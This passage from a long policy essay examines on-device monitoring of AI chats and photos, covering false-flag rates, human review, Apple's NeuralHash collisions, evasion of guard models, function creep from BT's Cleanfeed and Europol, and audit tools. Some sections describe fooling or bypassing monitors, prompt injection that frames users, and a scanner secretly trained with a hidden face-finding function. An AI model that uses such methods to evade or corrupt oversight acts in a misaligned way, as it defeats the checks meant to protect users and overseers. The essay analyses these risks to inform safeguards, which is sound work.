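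An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of users speak a language in which the monitor makes mistakes ten times as often as in other languages. The overall rate would be only 18% higher than if the monitor treated all languages alike, so a company could publish a low average while speakers of that language were wrongly flagged every few months. Publishing the rate for each language would reveal the difference, but the company would have to collect the data first.

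### What human review corrects

When monitoring runs on a server, trained reviewers can catch many of these mistakes before they reach the police. They may recognise a song lyric, or read the earlier messages and see that the user and the assistant are writing a thriller. In the first example, the monitor produced 9,000 correct flags and a million wrong ones. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the wrong flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, 8,550 correct and 10,000 wrong flags would remain. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 46%, about what the software would achieve alone if it made one-hundredth as many false alarms.

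OpenAI made only about 200 police referrals in a quarter, so its process must involve filtering on something like this scale. But in the example, reviewers would read the conversations of a million innocent people, who would be spared a police visit but lose some of their privacy.

Reviewing the flags also takes a lot of labour. At five minutes a flag, a reviewer working 35 hours a week could read 420 conversations, so a company that checked everyone weekly would need about 2,400 reviewers. Large companies can afford that. Abelson and colleagues note that Facebook alone had 15,000 human moderators and that critics thought it needed twice as many. Keeping reviewers attentive may be harder, because each would find about four real cases among those 420 conversations and could easily slip into dismissing everything.

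Reviewers can correct a mistake only if they have the information that explains it. Google's moderators looked at both fathers' photographs and confirmed the algorithm's flags. The pictures were for a doctor, but nobody could have learned that from the pictures alone. Someone reviewing a conversation with an AI has more information, since people often mention why they are asking, but many don't. Experts also disagree with each other. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional dependence, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. Deciding whether a stranger means what he types is unlikely to be easier than judging the assistant's replies.

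In the United States, police and NCMEC need a warrant to open a report of suspected abuse material if nobody at the company has looked at the content, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, and automated reports often lack the details needed for one. A phone that reported directly to the authorities could cause the same delay, because no employee would have seen the conversation.

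A local monitor must therefore either act without human review or send conversations to a reviewer. Acting without review is reasonable if the monitor only warns the user, who knows whether they are writing a novel and can ignore the warning. It is much harder to defend if the monitor notifies the police, who would receive more than a hundred wrong flags for every correct one in the first example. Sending flagged conversations to reviewers would expose the private conversations of the million people flagged by mistake.

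A second model could do some of the reviewers' work. The phone could send only flagged conversations to a larger model in an enclave, which would pass on the few that still looked dangerous. If that model dismissed 99% of the wrong flags, it would match the imaginary reviewers without anyone reading the conversations. But language models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. The larger model would probably recognise more song lyrics, but it would be no better than the phone's model at detecting that a user is writing a novel if the user never mentions it.

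## Can people switch off or fool a local monitor?

The errors described so far are accidents. But someone planning an attack has a reason to make the monitor miss it, and someone with a grudge may want it to flag an innocent person. Both errors are easier to cause when the monitor runs on a device the attacker controls.

### Why a copy on the device is easier to beat

Outsiders cannot examine a classifier that runs on a provider's own servers. They can test it by sending messages and watching what happens, but the provider can record every attempt and ban an account that keeps probing. Abelson and colleagues described this control over queries as the only real defence known in 2021 against people trying to copy a model or extract its training data.

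Someone trying to fool a local monitor has a copy of it and can test it on as many messages as they like, and the provider never learns about the failed attempts. A skilled device owner can also study the software or alter it so that it never flags a message.

Even the monitor's written rules are hard to keep private. Willison (2024) reproduced instructions, found in a test version of Apple's software, that appeared to belong to a safety filter for an image generator. The instructions listed twelve unsafe categories, including self-harm, weapons and terrorism. Such a list shows users what the software looks for, but it also helps the people the software is supposed to catch.

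### What happened to Apple's hash function

NeuralHash, the hash function in Apple's plan for photos, was already on people's iPhones as part of iOS 14.3, as Schneier pointed out in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021). On 18 August 2021, about two weeks after Apple announced the plan, a developer called Asuhariet Yvgar said he had found the hidden code and rebuilt it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Hours later, someone else claimed to have produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) collects the press reports.

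Abelson and colleagues write that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made images that matched the hash of a picture they had chosen, and had released software for making more. If the chosen picture had been on Apple's list, the phone would have treated these innocent images as matches.

Apple replied that this was not the version it would use for scanning. Its design also required 30 matches, a second hash and a human reviewer before Apple reported anyone, so a few planted pictures would not have been enough. Schneier complained that Apple had thought about the cryptography but not about how opponents would treat the system as a whole. That seems a little harsh, since the second hash would have caught many artificial matches. However, Apple planned to keep that hash secret and run it on its servers, where nobody could test it, and a monitor that works entirely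 on the phone has no such backup.

Hash matching is also easy to evade. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five common hash algorithms, though not NeuralHash. They could alter more than 99.9% of the images to escape detection while keeping them looking much the same. They had to be able to run each algorithm but didn't need to know how it worked. A company could accept looser matches, but Jain and colleagues estimated that it would then probably flag and decrypt more than a billion images a day. Adding the altered copies to the list would not help much either, because the possible alterations are too varied.

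NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, although Apple has not said what it now does. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*) tested it on photographs that had not been altered to fool it. With pictures of faces, they found several collisions after about 65,000 images, whereas an ideal hash of that length would need about 280 trillion. NeuralHash also failed to match more than 20% of the pairs that a person would consider the same picture. Apple reproduced all of their results. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the model with one that outsiders had not reverse-engineered, but the researchers could still run the new model, which performed about as badly.

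These results make Apple's estimate of accidental errors look too low. About 65,000 images form roughly two billion pairs. If one pair in two billion collides, a photo of a face compared with a list of a million other faces would wrongly match about once in 2,000 tries. Apple assumed a rate of once in a million, which was meant to be cautious. The true rate is unknown because the researchers used portraits of celebrities, and a real list of abuse images would contain different pictures. But people photograph the same few faces repeatedly, which makes a threshold of 30 less protective.

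### Text is no safer

Recent work finds that text classifiers also fail often against people who try to fool them. Young (2025) tested ten public guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and the best one's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published test prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

Better training may narrow that gap, but a small filter has a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell every harmful prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some puzzles are quick to set but slow to solve. A prompt can therefore hide a meaning that the model has enough time to recover but a faster filter does not.

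Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct for the proof is contrived. Their theorem also concerns hidden requests, not plans that a person describes openly. Still, the theorem is a reason to worry about pairing a very capable assistant on a server with a small monitor on a phone. The difference in capability is smaller if the assistant runs on the phone too.

In that case the monitor could also read the assistant's internal activity. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) advises against relying only on filters that read text, and recommends adding monitors that read internal activity because they can be harder to bypass.

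### Avoiding the monitor altogether

Most people who want to avoid a monitor could do so without fooling it. They could open another company's assistant, use an old phone, or download a model and run it without a monitor.

Abelson and colleagues similarly point out that people can escape a scanner in a messaging app by changing apps. They note that most users might stay anyway because their friends use the same app. This reason doesn't apply to AI assistants, because someone can switch to another assistant without persuading anyone else to move.

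Running a model at home used to take some expertise. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, set one up on a Windows laptop in about five minutes. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, argues that people need neither an expensive computer nor specialist knowledge to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. People also avoid the big providers for lawful reasons. Lee, for example, used an open-weight model through a web service to research a leak about government employees.

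Stricter rules on the main assistants can push users towards these alternatives. Prakash (2026), in *Local AI Weekly #9*, reports that cloud assistants have started refusing to help with reverse engineering, and tells readers that their local model won't refuse. Downloadable models can have safeguards too, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that these are much easier to remove than a closed model's. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that none of the methods that providers of closed models rely on, including content classifiers and enforced usage policies, gives reliable assurance once anyone can alter and redistribute the model.

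A model that runs on a laptop is weaker than the best ones on servers. The difference matters much more to someone who needs expert help with a weapon than to someone who wants to talk through a grudge.

Avoidance also makes the remaining flags less reliable. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a billion users are planning an attack, and the monitor detects 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, so about 47% of its flags are correct. If half of the 10,000 go elsewhere, the monitor still flags about 10,000 harmless people but only 4,500 dangerous ones, and the share of correct flags falls to 31%. If nine in ten leave, it falls to 8%.

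### Getting someone else flagged

Attackers can also plant content that makes an innocent person look guilty. Abelson and colleagues write that people already harass journalists by sending them child abuse images and then reporting the journalists to the authorities. Automatic reporting could make this much easier to do on a large scale, using content that looks innocuous to the victim. Offenders or protesters could also flood the system with false matches until its reviewers could not keep up.

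Other people can plant text in a conversation with an AI, even though the user normally writes one side and the assistant the other. Someone who can unlock the phone could type a threat. An outsider who cannot touch the phone could put text in a web page, an email or a document that the assistant reads.

The planted text could cause a false flag if the monitor reads it as part of the conversation and attributes it to the user. It could also contain hidden instructions that lead the assistant to write something alarming, which is the kind of prompt injection discussed earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that such attacks were succeeding less often, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Language models can also misjudge harmless text that someone has made to look bad. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing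 Harmless Content* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were more easily misled into flagging normal posts as hateful than into passing hateful ones.

A monitor in the assistant's app can limit the damage by tracking where each passage came from. Text from a web page should not count as evidence about the user, and neither should a reply that the assistant wrote after reading it. A monitor that reads the screen could not easily tell such text from the user's own words.

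Even a record of sources would not settle every case, because people paste text that others wrote. A woman who receives a threatening email from her ex-husband may copy it into the chat and ask what to do. Her side of the conversation then contains a death threat, though nobody has attacked the monitor. A language model would probably classify the message correctly if she explained where the email came from, but it might not if she only pasted the email and wrote "help". If a flag were then sent without the text, the police could not tell from it that she was the victim.

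The harm an attacker can do by planting a flag depends on how the monitor responds. Showing a helpline wastes a few seconds of the victim's time, but if the monitor contacts the police or closes an account, the attacker can use it to hurt the victim.

### Locking down the device

A company could try to prevent tampering by using remote attestation on the user's device, so that the assistant would work only if the approved monitor was present and unaltered. This could block many attempts to switch the monitor off.

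Attestation would not make the monitor more accurate. Someone could still test messages on an approved phone to find ones the monitor misses, particularly if it showed its warnings to the user. Apple's plan hid match results from the phone to prevent this kind of testing, but a monitor meant to warn people cannot hide its warnings from them. Attestation also would not affect a different assistant or an old laptop. To prevent people from running unmonitored models, manufacturers would have to block every program they had not approved, on computers as well as phones.

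Locking down devices this way would do a lot of harm and only partly solve the problem. Owners could no longer change the software on machines they had paid for. People who install an independent operating system, sometimes for better privacy, could lose access to the assistant. Small developers would need permission to distribute a program from a manufacturer that might be a competitor. Security researchers would lose access to the software they test. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and found that it handled faces badly, which they could not have done with a perfectly sealed phone.

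Abelson and colleagues note that many older Android phones no longer receive security updates, so a company could not be sure of keeping a monitor on them secret. If the company required monitoring only on secure phones, people who wanted to avoid being monitored would have a reason to buy less secure ones.

Locking makes more sense when the person it protects wants it. Someone recovering from a suicidal crisis might choose a monitor whose settings take a day to change, so that they couldn't switch it off in the middle of the night. A parent might also lock the settings on a young child's tablet. Neither case requires manufacturers to lock everyone's devices.

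### Who would not try to evade it?

Successful evasion is a decisive objection only to a monitor that has to catch people who are trying to evade it, though critics sometimes treat it as decisive against any monitor. Many users are not trying to evade monitoring. The people counted in OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations, for example, were writing to a service where the company can read every word, and they were not hiding from the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but it also warns about highly motivated attackers.

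Some offenders are careless too. The Palm Beach man repeatedly described his plans to ChatGPT, and OpenAI still files many reports of suspected child abuse material, long after such scanning became common knowledge. A monitor would probably catch some people like this. But the Tumbler Ridge killer had a second account, and every well-publicised arrest gives others a reason to be more careful.

People's willingness to put up with a monitor also depends on what it does. A user may dismiss an annoying crisis message and carry on, but one who fears that the monitor will send police to their door has a much stronger reason to leave, even if they are in despair and no danger to anyone else. Reporting could therefore drive away some people whom a private warning would have helped.

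Users' ability to switch off or fool a monitor matters least when its purpose is to warn people in crisis or protect young children. Young children are unlikely to look for a way round the software, though a determined teenager can borrow a friend's phone. A monitor can also catch an assistant's mistakes when the user didn't want the harmful answer, such as encouragement to stop eating. It might also make someone who has typed a threat in anger stop and think.

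Searching for known abuse images would still catch careless collectors, but the collisions and easy evasion make it a poor basis for automatic reports. Monitoring is worst at finding determined attackers. They have the strongest reason to avoid the monitor and the easiest way to do it, which is to run a free model on a laptop, while the harmless people it flags by mistake remain monitored.

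## What keeps the monitor from being turned to other targets?

People with a monitor on their phones have to trust that it will keep looking only for what its maker announced. The provider can add a target in a routine update, or a court or government can order it to add one. Someone who supplies entries for the target list can include one that doesn't belong, and whoever trains the model can secretly build in a second function.

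Abelson and colleagues expected courts to order that scanners block intimate images shared without consent, and copyright owners to sue after that. In a summary of their work, Anderson adds that even if the engineering on the phone were perfect, the phone's owner would have to trust everyone who chooses the scanner's targets or trains its models.

### A new target in one sentence

How hard it is to redirect a monitor depends on how its targets are specified. Someone adding to a list of hashes needs a particular picture, while a provider teaching a classifier a new category has to collect and label examples, then retrain and test the model.

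A guard model that follows a written policy needs none of this. Suppose the policy on the phone reads, "Flag any message in which the user plans to hurt a particular person." Anyone who can edit that file could add "or plans to attend an unauthorised demonstration", and the monitor would apply the new rule to the next message. The model's weights would stay the same, so an inspector who compared only those with the published version would find no difference. The *AdaGuard* results suggest that even a model small enough to run on a phone would apply the new rule fairly well.

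An editor could also change a definition without changing the rule. If "violence" were redefined to include damage to property, the monitor would start flagging people who planned to spray-paint a bank.

Providers have good reason to like written policies, because they can correct a bad rule in an afternoon. If the provider shares the policy, outsiders can also read it in a way they cannot read a trained model.

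### A face hidden in an image scanner

*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) showed how much someone could hide in a trained model. Its hypothetical attacker supplies the scanning model to messaging companies, perhaps under a government mandate, and wants to find pictures of one person on other people's phones.

The scanner uses a perceptual hash, as Apple's did, and turns each picture into 256 numbers. The phone flags a picture if its numbers are close enough to those of an entry on the list. Jain and colleagues trained an ordinary scanner on a million pictures. They made edited copies of each one and trained the scanner to give copies of the same picture similar numbers and different pictures numbers that are far apart.

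For the scanner with a hidden function, they added 100 photographs of the target and trained the model to treat them all as copies of a single picture. They also added photographs of other people and trained it to keep every one of those apart, even two photographs of the same person. This stopped it from becoming a general face recogniser, which an auditor might have noticed. The training minimised a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

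Total loss = (1 − *w*) × copy-detection loss + *w* × face loss

Here *w* sets how much the face task counts. Jain and colleagues trained ten such models, each for a different target, and ten ordinary ones. The table gives the median results.

| | Ordinary scanner | Scanner with hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| New photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Copy-detection score, out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
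| Photos of other people mistaken for the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |
| All false matches on a general set of pictures, per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden function did not make the scanner worse at its official job. The scanner did misidentify more strangers as the target, but these errors would go unnoticed among the thousands of false matches it produces with or without the hidden function.

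The function does nothing until the list contains an entry with the target's numbers. Putting the target's photograph on the list would expose the scheme, so Jain and colleagues made small changes to an unrelated picture until the scanner gave it those numbers. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. The altered picture looked almost identical to the original, and one such entry let the scanner find 67.2% of new photos of the target. An auditor who opened every file on a real list would see only pictures that seemed to belong there.

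Jain and colleagues argue that an auditor with the model and the list of hashes, but not the training data, would suspect nothing, because the model's internal activity looked much the same for pictures with and without faces. An auditor could easily find the function by testing the scanner on photographs of the target, but would first have to know who the target was.

The attack has practical limits. It worked nearly as well with 50 training photographs as with 100, but much worse with fewer than 50. Under Apple's design, someone would have needed about 45 pictures of the target on their phone to reach the threshold of 30 matches, and Apple's second hash would probably have rejected those matches unless the attacker had tampered with it too. Jain and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees the flagged pictures, for example because a law requires all of them to be sent to a public authority.

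This experiment used images, so the 67% doesn't apply to text, but the general lesson probably carries over. When Jain and colleagues trained one scanner to look for ten people at once, it still found 51.3% of new photos, and they suspected a larger model could hold more targets. Guard models for text are usually much larger than this scanner.

### How a child-abuse filter came to block film piracy

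In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched a filter called Cleanfeed. It blocked web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of child abuse images. McIntyre's *Newzbin2* (2011) quotes a BT director's assurance from that year that if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed grew too great, the company "would simply cancel the project". The director also thought copyright owners were unlikely to choose BT as the company to sue.

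Six film studios went to court to make BT block Newzbin2, a website that helped its members download pirated films and whose unknown operators seemed beyond the reach of the English courts. A film industry representative explained that they chose BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place". The studios saw the claim as a test case and planned to seek similar orders against the other large providers, according to SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011).

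On 28 July 2011 the High Court ruled for the studios. *Court Requires ISP to Block Access to Site* (Prosser, 2011) summarises BT's defences, including that the order would impose general monitoring and lacked a sufficient basis in law. Mr Justice Arnold rejected them all. He described what the studios wanted as "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose" (quoted by McIntyre). He added that BT accepted it was feasible and did not suggest it would cost too much. A company with no existing filter could have disputed both the feasibility and the cost.

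SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces the final order of 26 October. Under the order, using Cleanfeed is enough for BT to comply, and the studios can add further addresses for the site by writing to BT. BT can suspend Cleanfeed temporarily if the studios agree in writing. After the order, BT's plan to cancel the project if others tried to extend it was no longer much of a safeguard.

More orders followed, and by October 2014 film studios, record companies and the Premier League had obtained blocks on 41 websites, going by the list in the High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014). The providers had stopped opposing these orders after the BT case, and the court granted most of them without a hearing. In *Cartier*, the owner of the Cartier and Montblanc brands asked for blocks on six websites that sold counterfeits. Arnold granted the orders,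 even though Parliament had provided for such blocks in copyright cases but not in trade mark cases.

This history supports the prediction about copyright owners that Abelson and colleagues made ten years later, but it is weaker evidence for their larger fears, because Cleanfeed blocked websites and did not report anyone, its first expansion followed a public trial, and many people would be happy to see pirate sites blocked.

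### What Europol asked for

Police have also shown interest in using scanners more widely, even before anyone has built them. In July 2022, weeks after the European Commission proposed a law on scanning private messages for child abuse material, the head of Europol, the EU police agency, met a senior Commission official. Citing the minutes, Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini (2023) report in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* that Europol asked for unfiltered access to the data and wanted the technology applied to other crimes.

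A later Computer Weekly investigation, *Hungry for data*, quotes the minutes: "All data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement". Europol also said it needed good data to train algorithms. In its reply to the investigation, Europol said its use of personal data was tightly supervised.

The Commission described the proposal differently. Techdirt's *EU Commissioner Pens Barely Coherent Defense Of Spying On Everyone* quotes the commissioner responsible, Ylva Johansson, who wrote that detection systems would serve "the sole purpose of detecting and reporting child sexual abuse". She may well have meant it, but a later commissioner could decide otherwise. The minutes are evidence of what Europol wanted, but do not show that it got any of it.

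### Where limits have held

A slippery-slope argument has to explain why each step makes the next more likely. The BT case provides an explanation. Once a company has paid for a filter, adding another target costs little, and the company can no longer tell a judge that blocking is impossible.

Some British internet providers did limit their filters to the original purpose. The High Court found that TalkTalk used its child-abuse filter for nothing else, and that Sky had spent a six-figure sum on a separate system for copyright orders. But both companies still had to block the pirate sites, so keeping the systems separate did not spare their customers the wider blocking.

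Regulators have had some success too. After police took over EncroChat, Europol copied more than 60 million of its messages and planned to train seven models to pick out suspicious conversations. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, began a formal review despite Europol's objections. Solomon's *Hungry for data* (2025) reports that Europol stopped the project by February 2021 and never used the models in its operations. Europol had no explicit legal mandate to use AI in criminal investigations until a new regulation gave it one in June 2022.

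These limits held as long as extending the monitoring required new equipment or a new law, or an outside body could demand documents. A guard model that follows a written policy can be given a new target by editing the policy, with no new equipment. Anyone who installs one on millions of phones is therefore relying on the law, and on somebody noticing the edit, to prevent other uses.

### What logs, builds and curators can prove

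One way to make changes to the monitor noticeable is to record every version in a public log like those Meta uses, ideally built so that nobody can delete old entries. The phone refuses any version of the policy, model or program that isn't in the log. A provider therefore cannot secretly send a special version to a single dissident, but a logged version could still be harmful.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) how Apple logs the software for its Private Cloud Compute servers and publishes it in the form the servers run. Apple does not publish all of the source code, but researchers can still search the software for bugs, with more effort.

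Reproducible builds deal with this gap. The provider publishes the source code and exact instructions for turning it into a program. Anyone who follows them should get a file identical to the one on the phone. If the two files match, the program on the phone came from the published code, and readers of that code can see which policy file it loads and where it sends flags.

The method doesn't extend easily to a trained model. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training procedure. Repeating the training is expensive and rarely produces exactly the same weights. A provider also could not publish training data that included abuse images or messages from people in crisis.

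A provider can also require several curators to agree, as Apple planned for its list. The phone would accept a new target only with digital signatures from, say, a children's charity, a civil-liberties group and a patients' organisation in different countries. This would not stop the attack by Jain and colleagues, because every curator would see a picture that looked illegal and approve it. Curators are more useful for a written policy, since each can read the new sentence and refuse to sign. Governments could still pass laws forcing the provider to drop the requirement, but they would have to do that openly.

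### Proofs about a secret list

Hash lists pose a special problem because outsiders cannot inspect the pictures behind them. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed cryptographic protocols that let the public check some facts about a list while the list itself stays secret. The protocols work with existing designs of the kind Apple proposed, and they provide three things:

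- **Certification of the list.** Outside groups certify that they approve the set of hashes, and users can verify this.
- **Proof of absence.** The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. A newspaper could ask about the photograph of the man in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square, for instance.
- **Notice of false matches.** Users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures.

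Each of these safeguards depends on people as well as mathematics. The certificate is only as trustworthy as the groups behind it, and someone has to think of the right picture to ask about. Users receive notice only after a false match. Notice might still be the best defence against a hidden function, because someone who learned that their phone had flagged an ordinary portrait would have evidence to show a journalist, but this works only if the people running the system admit that the match was false. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

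Their proofs that something is absent from a list have no simple equivalent for a guard model, because it contains no list. Even how it classifies one sentence doesn't determine how it will classify a paraphrase.

### Checking a model that nobody can read

A log shows that a trained model's version is public, and signatures show that the curators approved it, but neither shows how the model behaves. Auditors have to test that by giving it messages it should ignore, such as prayers, arguments about elections or questions about contraception, and counting how many it flags.

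Such tests would probably expose a model that someone had retrained to flag political speech in general. They would probably miss one that reacted only to a certain person's name or to a march planned for next month, because the testers would have to guess the target, as with the hidden face. Testing also takes time, so a provider could help by updating the model only a few times a year and giving auditors each version a month in advance.

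A written policy makes auditing easier, but auditors still need to run tests because the model has to interpret the policy. A provider could leave the sentence about threats unchanged and retrain the model to apply it more broadly. The log would need to cover both the policy and the model, and auditors would need to repeat the old tests whenever either changed.

Checking where flags go is easier than checking what causes them. Ordinary code sends the flags, and a reproducible build can show that this code does nothing except display a warning on the phone. If someone then redirected the model towards political speech, users would see warnings about politics, and some would complain publicly. This test is cruder than a cryptographic proof, but it happens on every phone and doesn't require anyone to guess the target beforehand. It fails if the monitor reports silently to someone else, as the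 scanner in Jain and colleagues' experiment would.

### Secrecy against audit

Publishing the target policy helps people who want to evade it. If the policy flags threats that name a victim and a date, someone planning an attack can leave out the date. But if the policy stays secret, outsiders can't check whether it has been expanded to other targets.

Europol used the argument for secrecy when it refused to release its assessments of the privacy risks of its AI tools, saying the details could give criminals an advantage, Computer Weekly reports. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, repeatedly questioned the vagueness of such reasons. Members of the parliamentary group that monitors Europol asked for a detailed report on its AI programme and, according to Solomon, got four pages of generic description. Some of the secrecy may have been justified, but neither the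 public nor the parliamentarians could judge how much.

Keeping a local monitor's rules secret does little to stop determined evaders, who can work out the rules from their own phones. It mainly keeps ordinary users from seeing them. If a monitor only offers help to people in crisis, its provider could publish everything.

A list of known abuse images is different, because publishing the images would be a crime and a way to look up entries would show offenders which pictures they could trade undetected. Certification and proofs of absence make more sense here than full disclosure. A provider could also let auditors examine secret material under a confidentiality agreement, or publish each policy six months after it took effect. Delayed publication would let people find out what the monitor had been looking for, but too late to help anyone it had already reported.

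### Whom does an AI on the phone answer to?

All these safeguards are designed for a monitor that is a separate program with a defined job. Green has a broader worry. Technology companies are building assistants that will read their users' messages and email, order their food and negotiate with their lenders, and he asks whom such an assistant will really work for.

Green's argument starts from the scanning laws that the EU and Britain have debated. Software can find known abuse images without AI, but the proposals also covered grooming, hate speech, terrorism and fraud. One proposed British amendment even covered pictures of migrants crossing the Channel in small boats. Finding such things takes software that understands private conversations. Green thinks nobody had put these proposals into effect partly because such systems are very hard to build and technology companies had resisted building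 them. If the companies now build capable assistants for their own reasons, that obstacle disappears.

The police would then not need a new scanner, because they could ask the assistant whether its user had written anything hateful in their private notes or might be cheating on their taxes. Officials could even call this good for privacy, since no officer would read anything unless the answer was yes. Green concludes that it makes no difference whether the model runs on the phone or in sealed hardware, and that "the only question that remains is who is given access to talk to it".

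The strongest reason to doubt that a narrow target policy will stay narrow is that the assistant on the same phone could still answer any question about the user, even if the provider published the monitor's full policy and followed it. Removing the monitor would not remove that ability.

Green goes a little too far in dismissing technical choices. Before the police could question an assistant, someone would have to add a way for outsiders to send it questions and receive the answers. On a phone with logged, reproducible software, researchers could find that addition and warn people about it. But if a law openly required the addition, researchers would only confirm what people already knew, and users would have to persuade legislators to repeal the law.

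## Who should receive a flag?

A monitor that flags only what it said it would can still do harm by alerting the wrong person. A parent who learns that their teenager has written about suicide might help, but might also respond with violence. Recipients also need different amounts of information. A friend needs only a reason to call, whereas the police can do little about a threat without knowing whom it concerns.

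### The user alone

Apple's Communication Safety, a feature for children's accounts, checks photos and videos on the child's own device. If the software detects nudity, it blurs the photo or video, warns the child and offers ways to get help, such as messaging a trusted adult or blocking the sender. With iOS 27, Apple extended detection to gore and violence. Apple turns the feature on by default for users under 18, and says it receives neither the photos and videos nor any indication that the software has detected something.

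Apple originally planned to notify parents too. Under the design it announced in August 2021, a child under 13 who viewed or sent an explicit picture despite the warning would have triggered a notice to the parent's account. Teenagers from 13 to 17 would have seen only the warning. The digital rights group EFF objected that parents are sometimes the ones harming the child. A ten-year-old might photograph bruises under her clothes that a parent had caused, and the software might mistake the photo for a nude picture. A notice could also reveal that a child was gay. EFF cited a study in which half of homeless LGBTQ young people feared that their families would evict them for expressing their identity.

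Apple removed the notice before it released the feature. According to MacRumors (2021), the reason was the risk to children in homes with parental violence or abuse.

Parents have since regained a smaller role. From iOS 18, if the family has set a passcode, a parent must enter it before a child under 13 can view the picture. The parent learns about the picture only if the child asks. This is a good compromise for pictures from strangers, but Apple said in 2024 that the passcode was also required for sending pictures, so the girl with the bruises might need permission to send a picture from the parent who hit her.

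Google's Scam Detection checks phone calls in roughly the way a local monitor would check chats. On recent Pixel phones, a language model on the device checks the conversation for patterns typical of fraud. If a scam seems likely, the phone alerts the user with a sound and a vibration, and the user can hang up or dismiss the alert. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off until the user turns it on, and the phone neither stores nor sends any audio or transcript. The phone also beeps every few minutes so that the other person knows the feature is running.

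Several privacy specialists were alarmed when Google demonstrated its call-scanning feature in May 2024. *Google's call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn* (Lomas, 2024) quotes Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, calling it "incredibly dangerous". She thought it was a short step from detecting scams to detecting people seeking reproductive care or planning to blow the whistle on a technology company. Green predicted that within a decade, phones might have to prove they had scanned a message before a service would carry it. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent researcher, welcomed the protection against scams but pointed out that a similar model could block the user from continuing, or report them.

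Nadim Kobeissi, who had lobbied against Apple's photo plan, replied in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). He argued that Apple's plan was dangerous because Apple had designed it from the start to report people, not because it checked content locally. Spam filters have read email on people's own computers for decades. He found the worry about later expansion somewhat reasonable, but wanted evidence that Google or anyone else planned it.

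Alec Muffett, who has written a primer on end-to-end encrypted messaging, takes a similar view. In *Important Note*, he proposes asking who the software works for and whether it leaks "even one bit of data" to anyone else. A spell-checker works for its user and passes, while a feature that exists to serve the police or an abstract aim such as preventing terrorism fails. He does not object to Google's feature as long as no logs or other signals leave the phone. He also thinks critics harm their own cause by calling it client-side scanning, because supporters of compulsory scanning can then say that phones already scan everything.

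Kobeissi and Muffett are right about the feature as Google describes it, since only the user learns anything. Whittaker objects to what might come next, and the history of BT's filter shows that this worry has some basis. Muffett also expects that governments could demand reporting later, but says that people should resist it then, so the disagreement is largely about when to object. Objecting to every warning seems the weaker strategy for AI assistants, because companies are putting capable language models on phones anyway, and refusing a crisis message would not remove them.

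### Do private warnings change what people do?

Google offers little evidence that its warnings work. Its *Staying One Step Ahead* describes one Californian who hung up on a convincing call from someone posing as his bank. It also reports more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that figure covers all of Android's defences, including the many cases where the phone simply blocked the call or message.

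Better evidence comes from Pornhub's British site, which displayed a warning and a chatbot between March 2022 and August 2023 whenever someone used a search term on its list of banned words. An independent evaluation led by the University of Tasmania found that this reduced searches for sexual images of children, according to IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*. The site displayed the chatbot 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information about services that help people stop offending, or about one for every 1,700 displays.

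Scanlan's *reThink Chatbot*, the evaluators' slides, reports that the effect weakened over time and that most sessions included only one such search, so some of the people who stopped after a warning might have stopped anyway. Others may have gone to a different site. The fall in searches is still encouraging, because it suggests that a warning can interrupt people even when very few accept the help offered. Someone who is thinking of suicide may react differently, so a provider would need to test its own warnings and change the wording when people start ignoring them.

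### Parents

OpenAI and Meta both alert parents when a teenager's conversation suggests self-harm, and in both cases company staff read the conversation first.

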